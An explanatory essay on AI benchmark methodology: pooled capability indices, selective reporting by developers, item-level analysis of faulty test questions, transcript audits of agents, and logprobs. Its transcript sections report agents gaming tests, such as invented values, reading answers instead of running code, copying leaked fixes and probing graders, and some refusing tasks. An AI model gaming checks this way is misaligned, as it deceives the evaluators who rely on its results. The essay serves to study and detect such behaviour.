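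Any figure expressed in points is open to the objection that the scale may not be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 may not mean as much as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of scores comes from the model's assumptions, as it does with IQ, and that the acceleration of 2024 could be an artefact of measurement. Ho and colleagues' own check gives this some support. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it predicted scores just as well, so the data don't show which shape is right. The lag in months is less affected because it depends on when open-weight models reached a level that closed models had already reached, and stretching the scale would not change the order of the models.

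A developer can also build such an index using results that nobody else has. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview by combining internal and external benchmarks. Outsiders lack the internal scores, so they can't refit the index or compare it directly with Epoch AI's.

### Predicting scores nobody has measured

Researchers have also studied whether existing scores can predict new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for about 100 public models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted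 for about 80% by itself.

Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gain more ability from the same compute than others. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to the score they wanted to predict, using only weaker models, and checked it on stronger ones. This let them predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks from the results of less capable models. They did so without training any models themselves, whereas studying scaling had usually meant training a series of models at great expense.

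In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested how well published scores predict model rankings on other benchmarks, using 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They hid whole families of related benchmarks, computed a single overall ranking from the remaining scores, and compared it with the rankings on the hidden benchmarks. With their method, the rank correlation averaged 0.80 in one group of models and 0.84 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations were lower, at 0.77 and 0.80, when they used only ten well-known benchmarks.

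Missing scores cause much of the difficulty, because only 10% of possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. When Lin and Lin filled the gaps with averages and took the first principal component, the correlation in the larger group was only 0.65. A similar one-dimensional method that used only the reported scores reached 0.82. The hidden rankings also consisted of scores developers had chosen to publish, so the test can't show how well the method would predict unpublished ones.

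A single dimension also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", that corresponds to strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

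### What averages do to the weights

Ho and colleagues fitted their model to average scores because many benchmarks had no item-level data. They point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers are the same. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but contributes one score per AI model, just like a benchmark with a few dozen. With item-level data, they could have fitted their model to individual questions, and the split would have made no difference.

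Lin and Lin measured how much duplicate benchmarks change a pooled ranking by listing existing benchmarks several times. With equal weights, the copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Giving lower weights to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63 places. However, the lower weights can undercount a skill when developers report different benchmarks. A model with a score on only one of four near-identical benchmarks gets a quarter of the intended weight for that skill, so Lin and Lin recommend calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it reports. Their correction needs only a description of each benchmark, so researchers can use it even when every response is secret. But two benchmarks can have similar descriptions and measure different things, and without item-level results researchers have little to check the descriptions against.

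### When developers choose which scores to publish

All these methods assume that scores are missing at random. If developers tend to leave out bad scores, the published ones are a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most widely used, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

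The lack of overlap is a problem for pooling even if every developer is honest. A benchmark with a score for just one model adds nothing to the fit, because some difficulty value will always match that score exactly. Baack and colleagues covered press releases and company blogs but not system cards, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still appear in the longer document. Their figures show which benchmarks developers advertise, but not which tests they ran without publishing the results.

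A rough calculation shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five on which its model did best relative to what its general capability would predict. In Ho and colleagues' fit, scores typically miss their predictions by about 10 percentage points. If the misses are normally distributed, the best five of ten average 0.74 standard deviations above zero, so the published scores would be about 7.4 percentage points too high. In the middle of the curve, that adds 1.4 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 3.7 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At the recent pace of progress, the developer would appear one to three months further ahead than it is.

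If every developer selected in the same way, much of this bias would cancel out, because the fit would underestimate how hard the benchmarks are. The bias is a problem when some developers are more selective than others, or when one model's scores come from its developer and another's from an independent tester. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick. It therefore adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well, but this helps only with models that outsiders can use.

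Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming in their own data. They estimated each model's capability once from nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading lab had publicly reported and once from ten that none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on average, or between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could easily be chance. But it is also about as large as one would expect from the calculation above, and a test with so few benchmarks could well miss a real bias of that size. The test also does not cover the most direct kind of selection, in which a lab reports a benchmark for one model and drops it for the next, because that benchmark still counts as reported.

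### The best of several equal variants

Developers can also select among models. Before a release, a company may have several versions that differ slightly in their final training. Suppose it tests $k$ versions that are in truth equally good and publishes only the highest score. That score will on average exceed the true one by

$$c_k \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of one score, $r$ is the correlation between the chance errors of different versions, and $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table applies this to a test of 1,000 items on which every version has a true score of 70%.

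| Versions tested | $c_k$ | Expected best score, $r = 0$ | Expected best score, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.2% | 71.6% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 72.9% | 72.0% |

Versions that answer the same questions have partly correlated chance errors, so the last column is closer to the usual case. Even in that column, a company that tested 27 versions could expect to report a rise from 70% to 72% with no improvement. On a test of 198 items, the inflation would be more than twice as large. A reader who knew the number of versions could correct for it, but developers seldom publish that number.

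The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the one they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To show the role of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

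LMArena rejected much of this, replying that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, that it publishes a rating only for the version a developer releases, and that new votes after the release reduce the effect of a lucky start. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated the versions as equally good. If the versions differ in quality, a company that picks the top one is mostly picking a better model. Both sides are partly right, because a selected score reflects both quality and luck. New votes remove the luck but not the advantage of having tuned a model to voters' tastes, and more private tests give a company more chances to do that.

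A simpler problem is that a published score may not belong to the model that was released. In April 2025 Meta announced a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard, but the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta had released for download. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It tightened the rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. The ECI doesn't use ratings of this kind, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's September 2026 data puts Llama 4 Maverick at 133, level with DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 and almost 12 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a week before Maverick. Votes and benchmarks measure different things, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. LMArena also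 published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes, so readers could see that the winning replies were long, chatty and full of emojis.

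## Why checking a test needs the questions, answers and transcripts

Comparing two scores, or pooling hundreds of them, only makes sense if the tests work. If an answer key is wrong, a model loses a mark for a correct answer, and no calculation on the total scores can reveal the error. Exam boards find bad questions by studying how candidates did on each one. AI researchers have begun to do the same with models.

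### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty index is the average share of the available marks that models get on it, so a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers calculate discrimination by correlating, across models, each model's score on the item with its rest score, which is its total on all the other items.

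In this invented example, six models answer five questions.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score | Score if Q5's key is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Difficulty index | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | | |
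| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.87 | | |

For an item marked right or wrong, the correlation simplifies to

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $M_1$ is the average rest score of the models that got the item right, $M_0$ is the average for those that got it wrong, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the rest scores and $p$ is the difficulty index. On Q5 the rest scores, from A to F, are 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The three models that got it right average 1, the three that got it wrong average 3.33, and $s$ is 1.34, so the discrimination is −0.87.

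A negative value means models that do better on the rest of the test do worse on this question. The key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous in a way that only stronger models notice, or the question may measure something else. Suppose the key is wrong here, and A, B and C all chose the correct option. D had the same score as B and C, but correcting the key puts it 40 points behind them. The faulty question also distorts the figures for the other questions, because it counts towards their rest scores. Without it, the discrimination of Q3 and Q4 rises from 0.16 to 0.44.

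Six models are too few to reach a firm conclusion about Q5. If the question had nothing to do with ability, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the three models that got it right were the three weakest. A test with 1,000 such questions would produce about 50 false alarms, so researchers need results from dozens of models on the same questions.

Item response theory goes a step further and fits a curve to each item. In its common two-parameter form, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out, the chance that model $m$ gets item $i$ right is

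$$P = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to whole benchmarks, but here it applies to individual items. $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is the item's discrimination, which sets the slope. If $a_i$ is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. If $a_i$ is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is only weak evidence of ability.

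Researchers can also give the curve a floor for lucky guesses (25% on a question with four options) or a ceiling below 100%. A very low ceiling means that even the best models almost never succeed, perhaps because the question has no valid answer. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) points out another advantage, which is that items remain comparable even if not every candidate answered all of them.

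These methods usually assume that a test measures a single ability, which researchers can check with factor analysis. They find groups of items on which the same models tend to do well, and treat each group as a sign of a separate underlying trait, called a factor. An arithmetic test might have one factor for calculation and another for understanding long questions. The analysis doesn't show what each factor represents, so somebody has to read the items and work out what they have in common.

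### What the OpenEval archive showed

The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies these methods to its OpenEval archive, which covers more than 160,000 items. The number of models with results ranges from 11 to 252, depending on the dataset. The archive holds 10.7 million responses, but it would hold about 71 million if every model had answered every item once.

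The OpenEval team compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, with its successor MMLU-Pro, whose makers added more wrong options and had experts review the questions. They used 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions answered by 72 models from after June 2024. In their data, discrimination averaged 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. Some of that gap reflects a different mix of easy and hard questions. But MMLU-Pro also had higher discrimination among questions of similar difficulty, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four difficulty ranges with enough questions to compare.

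The oddest group was 144 MMLU questions that fewer than a fifth of the models got right. Guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, so the models as a group did worse than chance. The questions' average discrimination was −0.02, which means strong models did no better on them than weak ones. Some of the questions may simply be hard, with a tempting wrong option, but a reviewer looking for wrong answer keys could sensibly start there. Individual questions varied widely, with three having discriminations of 0.84, −0.07 and −0.45. With 66 models, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.12, so the −0.07 could easily be luck, but the −0.45 probably isn't.

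MMLU-Pro is also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. On 373 of its 1,000 questions, at least 80% of the newer models answered correctly. On another 22, every model got the same result, so those questions could not help rank the models.

Factor analysis revealed a stranger problem in Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of short reasoning puzzles. Each item lists which animals fear which and gives the species of a few named characters. The model must then make a simple deduction to say what one of them is afraid of. When the team grouped about 1,000 items by which models answered them correctly, the groups matched the animal in the answer almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another. The third group contained every "mouse" item and nearly every "cat" item.

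The models' scores seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, perhaps because a wolf is a common-sense thing to fear. If the models differed mainly in how well they deduce, the animal in the answer should hardly matter. A program could get about a third of these items right by always answering "wolf", or about a quarter by always answering "sheep". Factor analysis explains differences between models, so the result doesn't mean that none of them can solve the puzzles properly.

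The results for MMLU-Pro were more reassuring. Its four main factors looked like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts, and they spanned subjects. However, GPT-5 drafted the descriptions of those factors from the 100 items most closely tied to each, and the team regards them as exploratory.

The team acknowledges other limits. It tested different models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so some of the gap between the two may come from the models. Many models share training data or descend from one another, so 72 of them provide less evidence than 72 independent models would. If a test measures several abilities, a sound question about a rarer one can also have low discrimination. To check how much the choice of models mattered, the team expanded the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and redrew the sample 1,000 times. The estimates stayed close to the originals, with an average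 correlation of 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. Leaving out the models from any one of the largest developers also made little difference.

### When right-or-wrong marks are enough

Marks alone can identify questions that are likely to be faulty. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculated the range in which a question's statistics should fall if one average score summarises a model's performance. Experts then reviewed the questions outside that range and, across nine benchmarks, found that up to 84% of them were faulty. That figure does not show how many faulty questions the method missed. It might not flag a question whose answer key is wrong if the error affects strong and weak models equally.

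To confirm that a key is wrong, a reviewer needs the models' answers and the question itself. In the example, the marks for Q5 show that the best models failed, but not whether they all chose the same alternative. If they did, the key is probably wrong. If their answers were scattered, the question may be ambiguous or just difficult. The reviewer then needs to read the question to decide which answer is right. Reviewers also need the response text to find grading faults. CORE-Bench, for example, asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found that its grader rejected "light blue" as the colour of a line because the key was "blue".

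Contamination leaves traces in both the item marks and the response text. Item marks can show a model passing hard questions while failing easier ones on the same subject, which is odd unless it has seen the hard ones before. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the OpenEval paper, notes that exam boards that reuse questions also watch for items that suddenly become easier, because the answers may have leaked. A researcher could look for the same change in questions that had been online for a year, but a jump in the marks could also mean that newer models have learned the subject. The response text may help, for example if a model gives the exact expected answer to a long calculation without any working. The OpenEval team treats such signals as reasons to investigate, not as conclusive evidence.

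An audit of a public test can help outsiders interpret an unreleased model's score, even if they haven't seen its answers. Suppose researchers use other models' responses to show that the answer key is wrong on 6% of a test's questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 94%. If a developer then reports 97%, its model must have matched the key's wrong answer on at least half of the faulty questions. The model may have learned the key, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. Outsiders can't make even this limited check when the test is private.

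### Reading agents' transcripts at scale

Agents can go wrong in more ways than models that answer a single question. They can find an answer instead of working it out, or fail because a website was down. To look for such cases in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and published the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They checked 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks using Docent, a program in which a language model (here GPT-5) checks each transcript against a written rule.

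Agents took shortcuts on several tests. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents in eight runs came across the benchmark's own answers online, though in at least two of these runs the agent didn't use them. On CORE-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini searched the source code for an axis label instead of running the code, and in another run it guessed the results from general knowledge. DeepSeek V3 typed invented values into a script that it couldn't get to work.

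A ready-made agent from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer service test, loaded its worked examples from a file that contained test items. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 running this agent when Docent revealed the leak, and they discarded the whole set of results.

Broken environments were far more common than leaked answers. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause those failures, because agents also met them in tasks they completed. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Docent flagged obstacles in 44% of failures and 28% of successes. On AssistantBench the figures were 56% and 2%, but an obstacle counted there only if the agent never gave a final answer, so most of the flagged tasks were bound to be failures.

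Newer studies have found similar faults in other well-known tests. Mohl and colleagues wrote automated scanners for four kinds of flaw, including leaked answers and tasks agents could pass by guessing. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines on the final plot. Instead, it read the labels in the plotting script and never ran the scripts. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's history and copied it. Mohl and colleagues also describe a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of the tasks.

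Other teams routinely run such checks as part of testing. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, had a language model give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first step towards cheating, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or more meant its submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the checks. An agent that reads a solution file and then solves the task honestly would therefore get a much lower suspicion score than one that submits a bypass, though both might pass the task.

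*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on most of the benchmarks compared, reading transcripts also exposed serious faults in tasks that the agent had passed, so transcript readers were not simply flagging failed runs. In some cases, reading transcripts exposed more of these faults than reviewing the test materials alone.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on wrongly recorded failures. Two language models reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of those runs, including every run on which the models' verdicts differed.

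| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, one search engine failed and the next blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA. WebArena marked an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five books the task asked for.

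If the overall rate held for an agent with a reported score of 40%, about 6 of the 60 failures in every 100 tasks would really be successes, and its true score would be around 46%. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not estimate how many recorded successes were false. Shortcuts like those on CORE-Bench would lower the true score.

### How one score changed

Kirgis and colleagues examined one benchmark, τ-Bench Airline (the airline part of TAU-bench, without the leaky agent), in enough detail to recalculate its scores. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual measure credits the agent for each task according to the chance that it would succeed five times out of five.

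The researchers first used the item results to find suspect tasks. They looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones (negative discrimination). Two language models then read the transcripts with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

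In 25 of the 50 tasks, the researchers found faults that could make an agent fail even if it followed the rules. In nine, the answer key required something that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of those last eight, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

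When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the tasks they removed. Mismatches between the policy, the database and the answer key prove that those tasks were faulty. The rise alone doesn't prove it, because they had gone looking for low scores, and removing the lowest-scoring tasks from any test raises the average. A team at Amazon had separately checked the benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues removed.

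The corrected score still didn't show a difference that would matter to an airline. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the sound tasks, but in the 13 of those tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant one.

### Mistakes by automated readers

The τ-Bench study also shows why Kirgis and colleagues did the last check by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks and GPT-5 found 23, but Sonnet also flagged 9 sound tasks and GPT-5 flagged 12. If they had removed every task GPT-5 flagged, they would have kept only 15 tasks, two of them faulty.

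Results for other tests vary even more. When Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of Docent's flags by hand, between 87% and 100% were correct, depending on the benchmark. They didn't check how many problems Docent had missed, which would have meant reading long transcripts with no flags. Mohl and colleagues checked for both false alarms and missed problems. Using GPT-5.4 to read the transcripts, their scanner for leaked answers caught 70% of the cases that people confirmed, but about 60% of its flags were false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 42% of the cases. The same model caught just 17% of tool failures. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the two language models gave different verdicts or causes of failure for 74 of the 150 runs.

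Many of the false alarms came from missing context. The scanners flagged nearly every run of CVE-Bench for possible access to forbidden information, but CVE-Bench tests hacking, and finding such information is part of the task. They also reported missing software on CORE-Bench, whose makers had left it out because installing it is part of the test. Outside readers could make the same mistakes if a developer published transcripts without explaining how the test should work.

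Outsiders wouldn't necessarily need every transcript. Suppose that 5% of runs contain a certain flaw and that a human reader notices it 80% of the time. The chance of reading 75 randomly chosen transcripts and noticing nothing is then

$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.8)^{75} \approx 0.05.$$

If a sample of 75 transcripts shows no sign of the flaw, that is fairly strong evidence that it affects fewer than 5% of runs. For an automated reader that catches only half the cases, Mohl and colleagues put the number needed at about 120. The calculation works only if the sample is random, and a developer that picked the transcripts could leave out those that show the flaw.

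### What a transcript can leave out

Some faults never appear in a transcript. A bug in the grading program, for example, may stay hidden unless the developer also releases the grader's code or its record of each decision. A transcript also doesn't show what would have happened without a fault. Kapoor and colleagues could see where an agent had hit a broken tool, but to find out whether it would otherwise have succeeded, they would have had to save its state at that point, repair the tool and replay the run, which they couldn't afford to do.

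The agent's reasons can be just as hard to establish. Kirgis and colleagues describe "soft refusals", in which a model stops working on a task without explanation. The model may have objected to the task, run out of ideas or recognised that it was being tested.

Mohl and colleagues found a similar puzzle in a successful run. In one CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a secret key to break into a program. It wrote that the key was already known and used it, although the key wasn't in the instructions or in anything its tools had returned. The model had probably remembered it from training. But the security flaw was public, and a human expert might have known the key too. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine whether this was contamination or fair use of public knowledge. A researcher with access to the model could change the key and run the task again to see whether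 the model can find the new one.

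## What token probabilities and reasoning text add

A transcript shows what a model wrote, and logprobs (the log probabilities of tokens) show how close it came to writing something else. A transcript may leave out the reasoning text, in which many current models work through a problem before answering, because developers often remove it or replace it with a summary. Researchers have found many uses for both logprobs and reasoning text, but the leading developers have made both harder to get.

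### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose a model answers a four-option question about a drug dose. It gives option A a probability of 46%, B 44%, C 7% and D 3%, and the software picks A. The transcript contains only the letter A. The logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, are −0.78, −0.82, −2.66 and −3.51. A researcher can convert them back and see that the model gave C and D little probability and split the rest almost evenly between A and B.

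Without logprobs, a researcher can estimate B's 44% by asking the question many times, but that is slow. After 100 attempts the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,500.

If an answer is longer than one token, the researcher adds up the logprobs of its tokens:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}).$$

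Interfaces that offer logprobs usually return them for only the most likely tokens at each position, often up to 20. If the right answer isn't among them, the researcher learns only that it was no more likely than the last token on the list. The researcher also has to add up the probabilities of different tokens that begin the same answer, such as "B" with and without a space in front.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

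Logprobs can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score hides. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model has the same chance of getting each token right if it got the earlier ones right. The probability that the whole answer is right is then the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Logprob of the whole answer |
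|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | −6.93 |
| 0.80 | 11% | −2.23 |
| 0.90 | 35% | −1.05 |
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.51 |
| 0.99 | 90% | −0.10 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 per token adds about 11 points to the score, and going from 0.80 to 0.99 adds another 80. If each new model were slightly better at every token than the last, the scores would still stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

This calculation was central to a dispute in 2023. The year before, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) had collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. People concerned with safety worried that a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

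Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produced many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models get larger. When they gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family and counted wrong tokens instead of marking each answer all-or-nothing, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's highest-probability option was the right one. The jumps also disappeared when they rescored multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves. They could rescore only models they could query or whose outputs were public, which excluded several of the models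 with claimed emergent abilities.

Small tests made the problem worse. On a test of 100 ten-token answers, a model with a 0.50 chance of getting each token right would score zero about nine times in ten. A model with a 0.60 chance per token is six times as likely to get any given answer right, but it would still score zero more than half the time. Logprobs would easily distinguish the two models.

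Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), that people often want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei and colleagues had also noted in their original paper that the probability of the right answer could rise while accuracy stayed flat.

The two positions are compatible, as the table shows. The model's probability of getting each token right can improve smoothly while its usefulness, or the danger it poses, changes quickly. But an outsider who sees only that one model scored 11% and the next scored 60% can't tell whether the underlying skill rose gradually. Not every jump is an effect of scoring, either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their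 average prediction error in training fell below a threshold, even when the scoring was continuous.

Later work has tried to predict abilities using finer measures. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which keeps changing even when the success rate is close to zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let small models try each problem until they succeeded, which made even tiny success rates measurable. Their method needs no logprobs, but it takes a huge number of attempts.

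Scores on multiple-choice tests have been harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of the right option tends to rise predictably as models grow, but the mark on a question also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right letter a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong letter 15%, with the rest spread over other tokens. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The mark falls from 1 to 0 even though the right letter has become more likely. To predict the mark, a forecaster has to know the probabilities of answers that the model did not give.

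### Calibration and rare behaviour

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. Researchers can measure this by sorting answers into bands by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

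where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose two models both score 70%. The first gives a probability of 95% to half its answers and 45% to the rest, and is right 95% and 45% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, and a clinic could have a doctor check the less confident half. The second gives 95% to every answer, so its error is 0.25 and its confidence doesn't help the clinic decide which answers to check.

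Training can greatly change a model's calibration without anyone noticing it in the score. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's calibration error on part of MMLU as 0.007 after its initial training and 0.074 after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they have both the marks and the probabilities. If they instead asked a model to state its confidence in words, they would be measuring the calibration of those statements, which may differ from that of the probabilities.

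Logprobs can also help estimate the frequency of behaviour that is too rare to observe in testing. If a model gives a particular harmful response once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of missing it, yet a service that handles a million requests a day would produce it about ten times daily. A tester would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. But a tester who knows the exact wording of the response and can obtain the logprob of each token can add the logprobs together. The total would be about −11.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 100,000.

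The probability of one harmful wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, because a model can express the same content in many other ways. The risk also varies between prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of bad behaviour on a modest number of prompts and studied how the highest values grew as they added more. They used that growth to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts. Outsiders who want to score a wording of their own choice must be able to submit it for scoring or make the model continue from a partly written answer, because logprobs for the model's own output are not enough.

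### Why one probability can replace several attempts

If a model answers in a single token, a tester can score the item with the probability of the right token instead of 1 or 0. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a single marked answer is then 1/4, the sum of 1/12 from differences between items and 1/6 from luck in the individual attempt. Using probabilities removes the luck, which cuts the variance by two-thirds. On a test of 198 items, the standard error would fall from 3.6 points to 2.1.

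Repeated attempts approach the same limit more slowly. Two attempts per item cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths.

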